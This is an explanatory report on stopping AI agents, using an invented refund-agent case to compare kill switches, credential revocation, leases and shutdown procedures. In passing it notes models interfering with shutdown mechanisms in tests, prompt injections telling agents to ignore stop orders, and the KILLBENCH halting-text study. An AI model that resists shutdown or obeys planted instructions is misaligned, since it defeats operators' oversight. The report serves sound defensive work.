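# Stopping AI Agents: Engineered Kill Switches and Documented Shutdown Procedures

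## What is the difference between a kill switch and a shutdown procedure?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval at each step. Agents can send payments, change records and run code, so organisations that use them need a way to stop one that goes wrong. A kill switch, or hard stop, is a technical mechanism that halts an agent or removes its power to act, whether or not the agent cooperates. A shutdown procedure is a documented process in which named people decide to stop an agent, stop it and deal with the effects.

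In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the shop's policy and pays. It issues two $60 refunds a minute, or $7,200 an hour. One morning it starts to pay people who never returned anything. To stop it, the shop has to prevent any more wrong payments from leaving its account, which can take more than shutting down one program on one server.

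### The parts of an agent

A stop can take effect in several places. The model, the trained network that reads and produces text, cannot change the shop's bank balance by itself. As the legal scholar Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a model told to send an email only outputs a request, which another program has to carry out.

That other program is the harness, ordinary software that passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and keeps it going. Where several agents work together, a similar layer hands out the jobs. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* tells Australian government agencies to set one up and calls it an "orchestration layer". Tools are the services that the harness can call, here the order database and the payment service. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that open those services. If the shop revokes the payment credential,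 the model can keep producing refund requests, but no new payment goes through. Perez concludes more generally that conventional measures will halt the program whatever the model produces, because the program is conventional software. This depends on who controls the permissions.

Queued work and sub-agents can outlive the agent. Queued work is whatever the agent has already sent off or scheduled. If the payment service collects refunds and releases them every twenty minutes, killing the agent just before a release leaves 40 refunds, worth $2,400 in total, waiting to go out. Sub-agents are other agents to which the first has delegated jobs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that stopping one agent may require a separate intervention on each of its sub-agents. The paper proposes a revocation that invalidates every credential down the chain of delegation.

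*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a program may start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would then trigger new activity, so staff have to disable that task first. Lu, a researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, is writing about agents under test, but the mechanism is not specific to tests.

Memory also belongs on the list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) includes it among an agent's components, along with tools and external data. Memory matters mostly at restart, because an agent that reads the same bad saved instructions may go wrong in the same way again.

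### A mechanism and a set of instructions

A hard stop acts on one or more of these parts from outside. TechTarget, a business computing trade publication, suggests a kill switch for a support agent that pays refunds against policy. The switch would disable the agent, revoke its access to tools and force open sessions to halt. TechTarget places it outside the harness so the agent cannot override it. A chat message telling the agent to stop paying refunds is not a hard stop, because it works only if the model follows it.

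Companies already sell such mechanisms. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

A shutdown procedure is a set of instructions for people, and the rules for hazardous chemical processes offer a good model. *§ 68.69 Operating procedures*, a US federal rule in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), states that the owner or operator must write down the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. A procedure for the refund agent might require the duty manager to order a halt if the log shows payments without returns. The on-call engineer would then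 disable the agent, the finance team would list the wrong payments, and clerks would take over the open claims.

When an agent has to be stopped, a kill switch depends on equipment working as designed, while a shutdown procedure depends on people following a document. The two overlap, since a procedure can include pressing the kill switch as one of its steps, and a kill switch without a procedure leaves open who may use it and when. Perez goes further and argues that talk of kill switches hides most of the problem, because the switch is a technical artifact while stopping is a legal and institutional practice. That may slightly understate the role of engineering. Chemical plants, which Perez discusses at length, have automatic shutdown systems as well as trained operators with written procedures, and each covers failures that the other may miss.

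### Why safety specialists rank one above the other

This contrast is much older than AI agents. It comes from occupational safety, where specialists rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US institute for research on workplace safety, has five levels, which run from most to least effective:

1. elimination of the hazard
2. substitution of something safer
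3. engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation
4. administrative controls, such as training, job rotation and limits on access
5. personal protective equipment

For the refund agent, elimination would mean removing its payment tool. Substitution would mean refunding customers in store credit, which the shop can cancel, instead of cash. Engineering controls would include a daily refund cap enforced by the payment service and a kill switch that trips automatically. A written rule that a clerk must read the refund log every hour would be an administrative control. Protective equipment has no obvious counterpart.

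NIOSH ranks the upper three levels higher because they control exposures "without significant human interaction", whereas administrative controls need significant and continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. *Module 4 Hazard Prevention and Control*, a course text from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, says that administrative controls rely on people to follow them and don't protect effectively when people don't. It also says they cost less and are generally faster to introduce, which helps explain why a company with a new agent might write a shutdown procedure first.

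An organisation that installs a kill switch still needs to train its staff. OSHA's *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2025) advises employers that they will often need to combine methods, giving the example of an exhaust system, an engineering control that still requires training and periodic inspections. The ranking was developed for hazards to workers, so applying it to payment software is an argument by analogy. The analogy seems fair because the reason for the ranking, that people do not reliably follow written instructions, has little to do with the type of hazard. But it provides no figure for how much better an engineered stop would be.

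### The six links of a stop

Whichever kind of stop the shop uses, six things have to happen. Someone or something must detect the problem, decide that it justifies a halt, and act. The system must then reach a safe state, in which it does no further harm. Finally, someone must verify that it has stopped and recover from the effects.

| Link | What it means for the refund agent | What a hard stop covers | What a shutdown procedure covers |
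|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing payments to people who returned nothing | Only with an automatic trigger that watches the right signal | Log checks, complaints, rules on what staff must report |
| Decide | Judging that the errors justify a halt | Only where a preset limit trips the stop | Who may order a halt, and on what grounds |
| Act | Cutting the agent off | Its main job | Steps by hand, or an instruction to press the switch |
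| Reach a safe state | No refund leaves; claims wait for a clerk | In part: queued refunds and sub-agents may carry on | Holding the queue and handing claims to staff |
| Verify | Confirming that payments have ceased | Only if designers add a separate check | A named person who checks |
| Recover | Reclaiming money, fixing the fault, restarting | Little or nothing | Most of the work |

Suppose staff need 20 minutes to notice the wrong refunds and another 10 to agree on a halt. By then the agent has paid 60 of them, worth 3,600 dollars. A hard stop that works within seconds lets through perhaps one more, while an engineer who needs 5 minutes to switch everything off by hand lets through 10 more, worth 600 dollars. The hard stop therefore saves at most 600 dollars out of 4,200, because most of the loss occurs while staff are noticing the problem and agreeing to act. The proportions would be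 very different for an agent that did its damage in seconds, but even a hard stop would come too late if staff took half an hour to reach a decision.

People may not use a stop button even when it works. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents prove very little, but the known change between them was an administrative measure meant to get people to use an engineered control.

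Verification is easy to forget because the shutdown seems complete once the agent has halted. In Lu's design, an independent verifier checks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that access permissions have been withdrawn. Neither the agent nor the software that performed the shutdown can alter the verifier's criteria or records. In an emergency, the check comes after the stop so that it doesn't cause a delay. Lu adds that a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered. For the refund agent, it might confirm that the agent has stopped but not cover the payment queue.

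Recovery is more limited, because no switch can reverse a refund once it has reached a customer's bank. The shop can only ask for the money back, which is a compensating action, a new action that offsets one it cannot undo. For a restart, Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state that the agent will use again.

### Pausing, killing, rolling back and retiring

People use "shutdown" for four different operations. Pausing suspends the agent so that it can resume where it left off. TechTarget describes a "session quarantine" that holds a single thread or queue of transactions without crashing the rest. Killing ends the agent's run and cuts its access, possibly in the middle of a transaction. Rolling back returns the agent, its configuration or its data to an earlier known-good version. This repairs damage but does not stop the agent, so someone has to stop it first,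 and restoring the shop's order database does not recover any money. Retiring takes the system out of service for good. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that, under the guidance, secure decommissioning has to cover the agents, their data, memory stores, tools and system logs.

Official material also blurs these operations. One slide in *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a presentation by the US standards institute NIST, puts "kill switches" in brackets after "decommissioning mechanisms", as though stopping a system and retiring it were the same thing. The slide lists incident response plans separately.

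Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public information on 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others run autonomously but had no documented way to be stopped. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment, so a shop with one faulty refund agent might have to take down its delivery-tracking agent too. The researchers read documents and did not test the products, so some products may have stop controls that are not documented.

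### Why "switch" is only an analogy

The term "kill switch" brings to mind the red button on a factory machine. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, an overview of the international standard ISO 13850, an emergency stop must always be available, override other functions, and be triggered by a single human action. An agent's kill switch is nearly always software that tells other programs to end a process or refuse a key, so it can have bugs. TechTarget warns that a network failure can disconnect the switch from the agent and leave the agent running. Some exceptions use hardware. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* mentions Nvidia's Sentry, launched in late September 2026, as hardware-level protection that aims to quarantine agents that go outside their boundaries.

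A person usually has to press the kill switch. Okta, a company that manages digital identities, says on a support page that policy violations and anomalous behaviour do not trigger its kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server by hand, which takes three actions, while the machinery standard requires only one. Tokens that the agent already holds (temporary passes to other services) remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. A refund agent that was still running, with an hour left on its token, could pay another 120 refunds, or 7,200 dollars, after the kill switch was used.

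A hand-operated kill switch is therefore hard to place in the hierarchy of controls, as is the physical emergency stop on a machine. Leuze, a manufacturer that publishes guidance on machine safety, explains that an emergency stop needs a person to trigger it, so under the standard ISO 12100 it counts as partly organisational and ranks below technical protective measures. An edition of the emergency-stop standard that has since been replaced (ISO, 1996) allowed the function only as a backup and never as a substitute for safeguarding. By that logic, a manual kill switch for an agent is an engineering control only from the third link onwards, and the earlier links are only as reliable as the people watching the log.

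An automatic trigger removes that dependence, for instance by halting the agent when refunds exceed returns by some margin. But it can also cause a false trip, stopping the agent when nothing harmful was happening, say because the warehouse was late scanning a truckload of returned shoes.

When a person has to press the button, it may be unclear who that person is. IT Brew raises the question of whether, for AI inside business software, it is the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. Perez finds that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. In the refund case, the AI company can cut off the model, the shop can halt the harness, and the payment service can refuse to pay. If the shop cannot cancel refunds it has already submitted, only the payment service can hold back the 40 in the queue.

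## How does a hard stop for an AI agent work?

A hard stop removes something the agent needs to act. The refund agent needs a running program, a model to choose its next step, a route to the payment service and a credential that the service accepts. If the shop removes any of these, the agent can't make new payments. But each removal leaves other things running, and the delay before it takes effect ranges from seconds to an hour or more.

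### Why the stop has to come from outside

An in-band stop reaches the agent through its own inputs, such as the chat message "Stop making payments." An out-of-band stop acts on the agent's program, permissions or connections without involving the model.

An in-band stop can fail because the message reaches the model only when the harness next passes it input. If the harness is stuck in a loop resubmitting the same refund, the model never receives the message. A model that receives it may still give more weight to other instructions, such as one a fraudster slipped into a refund claim telling the agent to ignore any later order to stop. In tests, some models have also interfered with a shutdown mechanism they could reach.

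Experiments described below found that many agents do halt when given a written instruction to stop, so TechTarget goes too far in making the stronger claim that an agent with the option to ignore a kill command will ignore it. A safety device still needs to be more reliable than those instructions were.

A stop is out-of-band only if the agent lacks the permissions to undo it. Suppose the shop's switch is a file on the server, which the harness checks before every step. If the agent can run code under an account that may edit the file, it can undo the stop. The same issue arises in cloud services. According to Amazon's cloud guide *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, cutting off the current users of a role (a shared set of permissions) requires the PutRolePolicy permission. The refund agent's own account should not have it.

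### Stopping an agent that someone else runs

An out-of-band stop requires some control over the systems the agent depends on. If a stranger's agent visits the shop's website and files false refund claims, the shop cannot end that agent's process or cut off its model. It can refuse the claims or post instructions on its pages for visiting agents to halt.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) measured how well such text works. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 prompts for harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data. The researchers placed a halting text in the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped at once, stopped later or carried on to the end. They compared four kinds of text, including a direct command, a legal notice citing computer-crime statutes, and wording that an automated search selected because it worked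 on several other models.

The search-derived wording was the most effective, halting agents immediately in 47% of runs on average, excluding runs in which the agent had already refused the task by itself. The direct command did so in 46% and the legal notice in 23%. Rates varied widely by model, averaging 46% across all four texts for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 9% for Google's Gemma4. The highest rate for any combination of model and text was 98%. When the attacker had told the agent beforehand to ignore halting messages, however, the best text worked in only about 16% of runs.

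The texts also stopped harmless agents. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of legitimate tasks when the pages contained neither text, 22% when they contained the search-derived wording, and less than 1% when they contained the direct command. A shop that used such text would block its customers' legitimate shopping agents along with fraudulent ones. Lee and colleagues suggest inserting it only on sensitive pages, such as payment flows, which would block fewer legitimate agents.

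These rates are probably higher than a shop would see, because the researchers made sure that every agent received the text, while a real agent might never open the page. They also ran each combination only once and tested only web agents. They studied only persuasion, not blocking at the server or a shutdown by the model's provider, so the results are no reason to doubt a switch that the shop operates on its own agent. For the stranger's agent, refusing the claims looks like the better defence, since it works whatever the agent does with the text.

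### Stopping the program

The least disruptive way to stop the shop's own agent is through its harness. Once told to stop, the harness starts no further steps, so it sends no more input to the model and makes no more tool calls. A refund already sent to the payment service still goes through, and sub-agents with their own harnesses keep working.

The delay depends on how the order reaches the harness. If the harness checks for a stop order every five minutes, up to ten more refunds can go out before the next check. TechTarget recommends pushing the order through a messaging system and aiming for it to take effect within fractions of a second, but gives no measurements. The stop can fail if the harness itself is faulty, because a program stuck in a loop may never check for the order.

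Below the harness, the operating system can end the agent's process, or the cloud provider can switch off the virtual machine (a simulated computer on the provider's hardware) that it runs on. Neither needs a response from the harness, so both work on a frozen program. Sub-agents on other machines keep running, and copied credentials remain valid. The operating system can usually end a process very quickly, but staff may take much longer to find the right one if several copies of the agent are running. Many companies also use supervising software that restarts crashed programs, and unless staff switch that software off, it may restart the agent they have just killed.

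The shop or the AI company can also cut off access to the model. The agent then can't choose new steps, although the harness may finish those the model has already requested. The cut takes effect at the next request to the model, provided the model service has registered it. It won't stop the agent if the harness has a backup model for outages, because the agent will carry on with that one. It can also stop other agents that use the same account, such as the delivery-tracking agent if it shares one. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.

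### Stopping the actions

A tool gateway is a program that every tool call must pass through. During a stop, it refuses the agent's calls, starting with the first one after the order arrives, so none of them reaches the payment service. A gateway can also help with detection. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that it can inspect calls for sudden spikes in rate, unusually large data pulls or repeated permission denials.

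The gateway can stop only the calls that pass through it. If a developer gave the agent a payment key for direct use, perhaps during testing, the agent can still make payments with that key after the gateway blocks its calls. The designers must also decide what happens if the gateway crashes. A fail-closed gateway blocks all calls until someone repairs it, whereas a fail-open one lets them through unchecked.

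Blocking the agent's network access is cruder because it cuts off the payment service, the model and other agents together. The agent's process keeps running and can still change files on its own machine. Some firewall rules apply only to new connections, so an existing connection to the payment service may stay open. The block can also hamper incident responders if it cuts the channel that carries their commands and the agent's logs.

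None of these measures clears work that is already queued. The 40 refunds that can build up at the payment service will go out at the next release, which may be ten seconds or twenty minutes after the stop order, unless someone holds that release. Scheduled jobs also have to be held, because a job set for midnight will start then even if the agent that created it was stopped at noon. A hold on queued work fails if the payment service offers no way to place one, or if nobody remembers that the queue exists.

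### Credentials that outlive their cancellation

Revoking a credential works wherever the agent is running. How soon it takes effect depends on how the receiving service checks credentials.

Some services compare a key with a stored list every time a program uses it. Large providers keep copies of that list on many servers, and a deletion takes time to reach them all. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026), who writes for the security company Aikido, measured this delay for the keys that programs use to call Google's services. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16. The decline was erratic, and one minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded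 in one trial and only 5% in another. Google's console meanwhile stated that a deleted key could no longer make requests.

Two other kinds of Google credential stopped working much sooner, one after about a minute and the other after about five seconds, so the size of Google's systems cannot fully explain the delay. Google first declined to treat the delay as a security issue. In May 2026 it reopened the report as a top-priority bug, and the delay may have shrunk since. Leon advises treating the deletion of such a key as a 30-minute operation. The refund agent could make 60 payments in that time, worth $3,600.

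An access token is a temporary pass with a digital signature and an expiry time. A service can check both without contacting the issuer, which saves time, but it may keep accepting a token after the issuer has withdrawn it. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives one hour as the default lifetime for tokens from Entra, the company's identity service. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's set of software-development tools, may take up to an hour to react when someone deletes a user account, according to a separate guide also titled *Continuous access evaluation*. Temporary credentials for a role on Amazon's cloud, AWS, also last an hour by default, and customers can extend that to 12 hours.

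After a stop, anything that still holds an hour-long token, as in the Okta example, can issue up to 120 refunds, whether it is a sub-agent, a second copy of the harness or a thief. A 5-minute token limits this to 10 refunds, or $600. These are worst cases, in which the stop comes just after the agent receives a new token. If the stop comes at a random moment in the token's life, half the time remains on average, enough for 60 refunds with the long token and 5 with the short one.

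Providers can also block tokens that have not expired. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can revoke a role's active sessions. AWS then attaches a rule to the role that denies every request from sessions that began before the revocation or up to about 30 seconds after it, which allows time for the rule to spread. The rule applies to everyone who uses the role, so if the refund agent shares a role with the delivery-tracking agent, both lose access, and people who use the role may lose unsaved work. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes narrower conditions that can deny one session without blocking the role's other sessions. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, told IT Brew that companies should give each agent workload its own identity so that they can limit or revoke its access separately.

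Changes to access rules also take time to spread on Google Cloud, according to its *Access change propagation*. The table shows the refunds the agent would pay during each delay, assuming the shop's payment service behaves like the system in that row and the agent keeps paying at its usual rate.

| Way of ending access | Delay | Refunds still possible | Value | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
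| Delete a Google service-account key | About 5 seconds | 0 or 1 | Up to $60 | Leon, measured |
| Delete a newer-format Gemini key | About 1 minute | 2 | $120 | Leon, measured |
| Change an access policy on Google's cloud | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | 4 to 14 or more | $240 to $840 or more | Google Cloud, documented |
| Let a 5-minute token expire | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 10 | Up to $600 | Invented example |
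| Notify the service that a token is no longer good | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 30 | Up to $1,800 | Microsoft, documented |
| Delete an older-format Google key | About 8 to 23 minutes | 16 to 46 | $960 to $2,760 | Leon, measured |
| Let a 60-minute token expire | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 120 | Up to $7,200 | Microsoft, default lifetime |

### A pushed signal or a lease

The 15-minute row in the table refers to a pushed signal. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains the system behind it, in which the issuer and the services notify each other directly of security-relevant changes. A service can then refuse a token whose signature and expiry time are still valid. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Both the issuer and the service have to support the system, and Microsoft's first version focused on its email, chat and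 document services.

A pushed stop signal is fast when it arrives, but if the network fails or the receiving program has crashed, the agent keeps its access. A lease grants access for a short time and lapses unless a separate control service renews it. The control service stops the agent by not renewing the lease. If the control service crashes or loses its connection, the renewals also stop and the agent loses its access, so the lease is fail-closed.

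If the refund agent's payment permission were a 30-second lease, the agent could make about one more payment after the shop stopped renewing the lease. The payment service or the gateway has to enforce the lease using its own clock, because if only the harness checks it, a faulty harness can run past the deadline. A person or another system also has to be able to withhold renewal, since a lease that always renews automatically can't stop the agent.

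Leases make agents less reliable because any renewal can fail, and a 30-second lease needs 2,880 renewals a day. If the control service is down for ten minutes, an agent with a five-minute lease is certain to stop, while one with a 60-minute lease stops only if the lease expires during the outage, a chance of about one in six. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and reports that they made its services less reliable and worse to use "without eliminating risks".

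Microsoft extended tokens to as long as 28 hours for services that receive pushed revocations, and says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. That seems reasonable as long as the revocations arrive. If one never did, an agent with a 28-hour refund token could still make 3,360 payments, worth $201,600. Microsoft designed the system for office accounts, where the risk is a few extra hours of access to email.

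The two methods work well together. The shop could push a stop signal, which normally takes effect within seconds, and also put the payment permission on a five-minute lease. If the signal got lost, the lease would limit the loss to ten refunds. TechTarget recommends a similar fallback, switching the agent to a locked or limited mode when the stop system loses its connection. Companies can start with the expiring credentials that cloud services already offer, which Sherlock described to IT Brew as a way to keep agents from operating "in perpetuity".

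### Keeping the agent from starting again

A successful stop may not last. The AWS rule that blocks a role's sessions does not apply to sessions started more than about 30 seconds after the revocation. This lets human users log in again and go back to work, but many harnesses request new credentials automatically when the old ones stop working. Such a harness could be paying refunds again within a minute.

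A block on relaunch therefore has to remove the agent's right to obtain new credentials and cover every way the agent could be restarted, including by the supervising software, the scheduler, another server with a copy of the harness, or an employee who thinks the program has crashed. The block doesn't stop an agent that is already running, so the operator also has to end the running process.

### Immediate, orderly and supervised stops

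The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of industrial machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a category 0 stop as the "immediate removal of power". A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on.

For an AI agent, a category 0 stop corresponds to an immediate kill. The shop ends the process and revokes the credentials without waiting for anything to finish, which can leave a transaction half-completed. A refund involves at least two changes: the payment service sends $60, and the harness marks the order as refunded in the shop's database. If the kill comes after the payment but before the database update, the customer has the money but the order doesn't show the refund, and a clerk who takes over may issue it again. If the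 harness updates the database first, a kill between the two changes leaves a record of a refund that the customer never received.

The shop can guard against double payment by giving each refund a unique reference number and using a payment service that pays each number only once. TechTarget suggests that systems might roll back a transaction interrupted by a stop and lose only a little data. A rollback can work for the database entry, but the shutdown procedure has to deal with money that has already left the account.

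Category 1 corresponds to an orderly stop. The harness accepts no new claims, finishes or cancels the refund in progress, records where it stopped and exits. The shop then revokes the credentials. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*, from the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen, notes that a machine in this category keeps its power to perform the shutdown. The agent likewise keeps its payment credential until the harness exits, and the stop relies on a working harness. The stop therefore needs a time limit, after which the operating system kills the process even if the shutdown is unfinished. With a limit of 30 seconds, about one more refund might go out.

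An orderly stop suits an agent that has misread the returns policy. If an intruder may have taken control of the agent, an immediate kill is better, because one muddled order does less harm than giving the intruder another half-minute with the payment credential.

Category 2 corresponds to a supervised pause, in which the agent keeps its program, memory and credentials. This is useful while a clerk checks a suspicious batch of claims, but it is a poor emergency stop because one wrong command or software error can restart the agent with full access. Machine builders make the same distinction. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, explains that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutdown in the event of danger, while category 2 is only for changes of operating mode.

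A machine without power can do little apart from coast, fall or release stored energy. But software has no equivalent single power supply, and a category 0 stop of the refund agent leaves the payment queue unchanged. The closest equivalent to cutting the power may be for the payment service to refuse everything from the agent, including what is already queued.

### What companies sell

On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring AI agents inside a company. When an authorised administrator triggers the switch, it stops the agent, keeps the agent from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cuts off its access to the company's network. The product records each action in an audit trail. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reported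 that existing Falcon Guardian customers could use the switch immediately.

The announcement first promises that a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs", but later says the software stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer on which the agent runs. DQ Channels, a trade publication, also describes termination on the endpoint as planned. At launch, then, the switch stopped agents at a checkpoint for their traffic but could not yet end the process itself. The gateway seems to have been new too, since NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* listed an AI gateway among the components that were not yet available when the product came out in September. In its small print, CrowdStrike advises customers to base purchases on currently available features.

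Other companies had already announced kill switches for agents when George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said that everyone was building agents but "they never had the off button". Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* describes one that stops a single agent by revoking its access rights and leaves the others running. An administrator can reverse the action. Revoking rights agent by agent would avoid the shared-role problem, provided the company has mapped which rights belong to which agent. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several more, including one from Trust3 AI that can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold.

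Most of what is known about these products comes from the companies that sell them. Neither CrowdStrike's announcement nor the report on JetStream's product includes figures for how long a stop takes or how often it fails, so a buyer would have to measure both.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raised a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He accepted Kurtz's argument that brakes allow people to drive faster, but pointed out that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is working out in time which agent to stop. The refund example supports him, since most of the loss occurred before anyone ordered the stop.

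### The switch as a target

Anyone who can stop an agent can also stop it for bad reasons. A competitor, an extortionist or a disgruntled employee with access to the switch could halt the shop's refunds in the week after Christmas. Claims would pile up at 120 an hour until staff restored the service. This would be a nuisance for a refund desk, but a malicious stop could seriously harm a hospital or power company that relied on agents for urgent work.

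An attacker may be able to set off an automatic stop without access to the switch, by creating the conditions that trigger it. If the shop halts the agent whenever claims rise above a certain rate, somebody can flood it with false claims. If a low security score triggers the stop, an outsider could halt the agent by finding a way to lower the score. In-band stops are even more exposed. Lee and colleagues found that a direct command on a web page stopped nearly all of GPT-5.2's legitimate work, so a customer might be able to disable a refund agent by typing a similar command into a claim.

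A switch with broad powers is more attractive to attackers. On Amazon's cloud, anyone who holds the PutRolePolicy permission for a role can cut off everyone using that role. A vendor whose product can stop agents at thousands of companies is a more valuable target. An attacker might also want to prevent a stop, for instance by locking the administrators out of their accounts before misusing the agent. The shop therefore needs a second way to stop the payments that does not depend on the same login system, such as an arrangement to phone the payment service.

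These risks are a reason to limit who can use the switch, but too many restrictions would make it useless in an emergency. Machine builders chose speed and let one person trigger an emergency stop alone. A company can do the same for small stops and be stricter with large ones. At the shop, any member of the support team could be allowed to pause the refund agent, while stopping every agent in the company would take two managers. Restarting can be slower than stopping. If one person can halt refunds but two have to approve restarting them, a mistaken stop causes some delay, and a thief with one stolen password cannot switch a faulty agent back on.

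## What does a shutdown and rollback procedure do?

Before anything goes wrong, a shutdown procedure assigns named people to stop the agent and trace its mistakes. A hard stop can halt the refund agent within seconds, but someone has to order it or set the limit that triggers it. Afterwards, someone has to find out who received money by mistake.

The usual model for these procedures is incident response, the routine security teams follow after a break-in or a data leak. NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

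However, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes the guidance as being for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that misreads a returns policy is not an attacker. NIST plans to update the guidance for AI and, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, may add a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that these practices build on SP 800-61, include unauthorised payments as an example and can also apply to companies that deploy agents. A shop can adapt most of the steps today, because they cover who decides and what to record, whatever caused the incident.

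Suppose an employee edits the refund agent's prompt (the standing instructions that the harness passes to the model), and the agent starts making mistakes at 9:00. By 9:30 it has issued 60 refunds, 47 of them wrong.

### From the alert to the order

At 9:20 a warehouse clerk reports refunds for parcels that were never returned. The duty manager triages the report, quickly checking whether the problem is real and how urgent it is. The manager compares a few refunds with the warehouse scans and asks whether the scanners are running late, which would make the report a false alarm.

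Next comes a severity level. Nelson and colleagues prescribe no particular scale, but they suggest factors to weigh, including the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations and data, and how recoverable the damage is. The shop might use three levels:

- **Low:** a single wrong refund, which a clerk corrects while the agent keeps running.
- **Medium:** repeated errors that cost money, for which the duty manager halts the agent.
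- **High:** a suspected intruder or a fault in several agents, for which the directors join the response.

The 47 refunds are a medium case, unless the manager finds that a fraudster planted instructions in the claims, which restoring the old prompt would not fix.

The procedure also has to say who may order a stop. Nelson and colleagues write that an incident response policy usually names the roles that can disconnect or shut down technology, and that senior leaders may keep the decision for high-impact actions, such as shutting down critical services. Stopping one refund agent shouldn't need a director's approval, so the shop could authorise the duty manager to do it without asking anyone, and the on-call engineer to do it if the manager doesn't answer within five minutes.

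The manager gives the order at 9:30. In the ten minutes since the clerk's report, the shop has lost $900 to 15 wrong refunds. A default rule can shorten this delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for the most serious alerts from the company's monitoring of models in training and testing. The system pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

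Thirty minutes would be too long for the refund agent, which could issue 60 more refunds totaling $3,600 in that time. A five-minute limit would cap this at ten refunds totaling $600, but the shop would have to accept more false trips because staff can't always clear an alert in five minutes.

### Containing the damage and keeping the evidence

Containment means preventing an incident from spreading. The engineer triggers the hard stop, which cuts off the agent's access, then phones the payment service and asks it to hold the refund queue. The service last released refunds at 9:20 and will again at 9:40, so the engineer has ten minutes to stop the next release.

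Other agents may have the same fault. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the October practices advise suspending the training or testing of similar agents, depending on severity. If the shop's exchange agent uses the same edited prompt, the engineer should pause it too.

Before anyone repairs the prompt, the engineer saves it along with the model version, tool calls, logs and payment references. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop*, a blog essay about a payroll agent that proposes wrong corrections, warns that quick fixes can destroy the record of what happened. The risk is greater with AI models because they may respond differently to similar inputs, making incidents hard to reproduce, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes.

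When OpenAI's monitoring stops a software developer's agent, the company's *Misalignment monitoring* tells the developer to send no further actions, avoid automatic retries, keep the request references and tool records, and have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended work. OpenAI warns that a stop "does not undo earlier actions". An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that the system registered a block, so developers still have to check whether the work has stopped.

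Gathering evidence can conflict with stopping an agent quickly. Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue in a closed environment to watch what they do, but Nelson and colleagues caution that this delays containment and can be dangerous. If an agent is paying out real money, the shop should stop it first and settle for the evidence in the logs.

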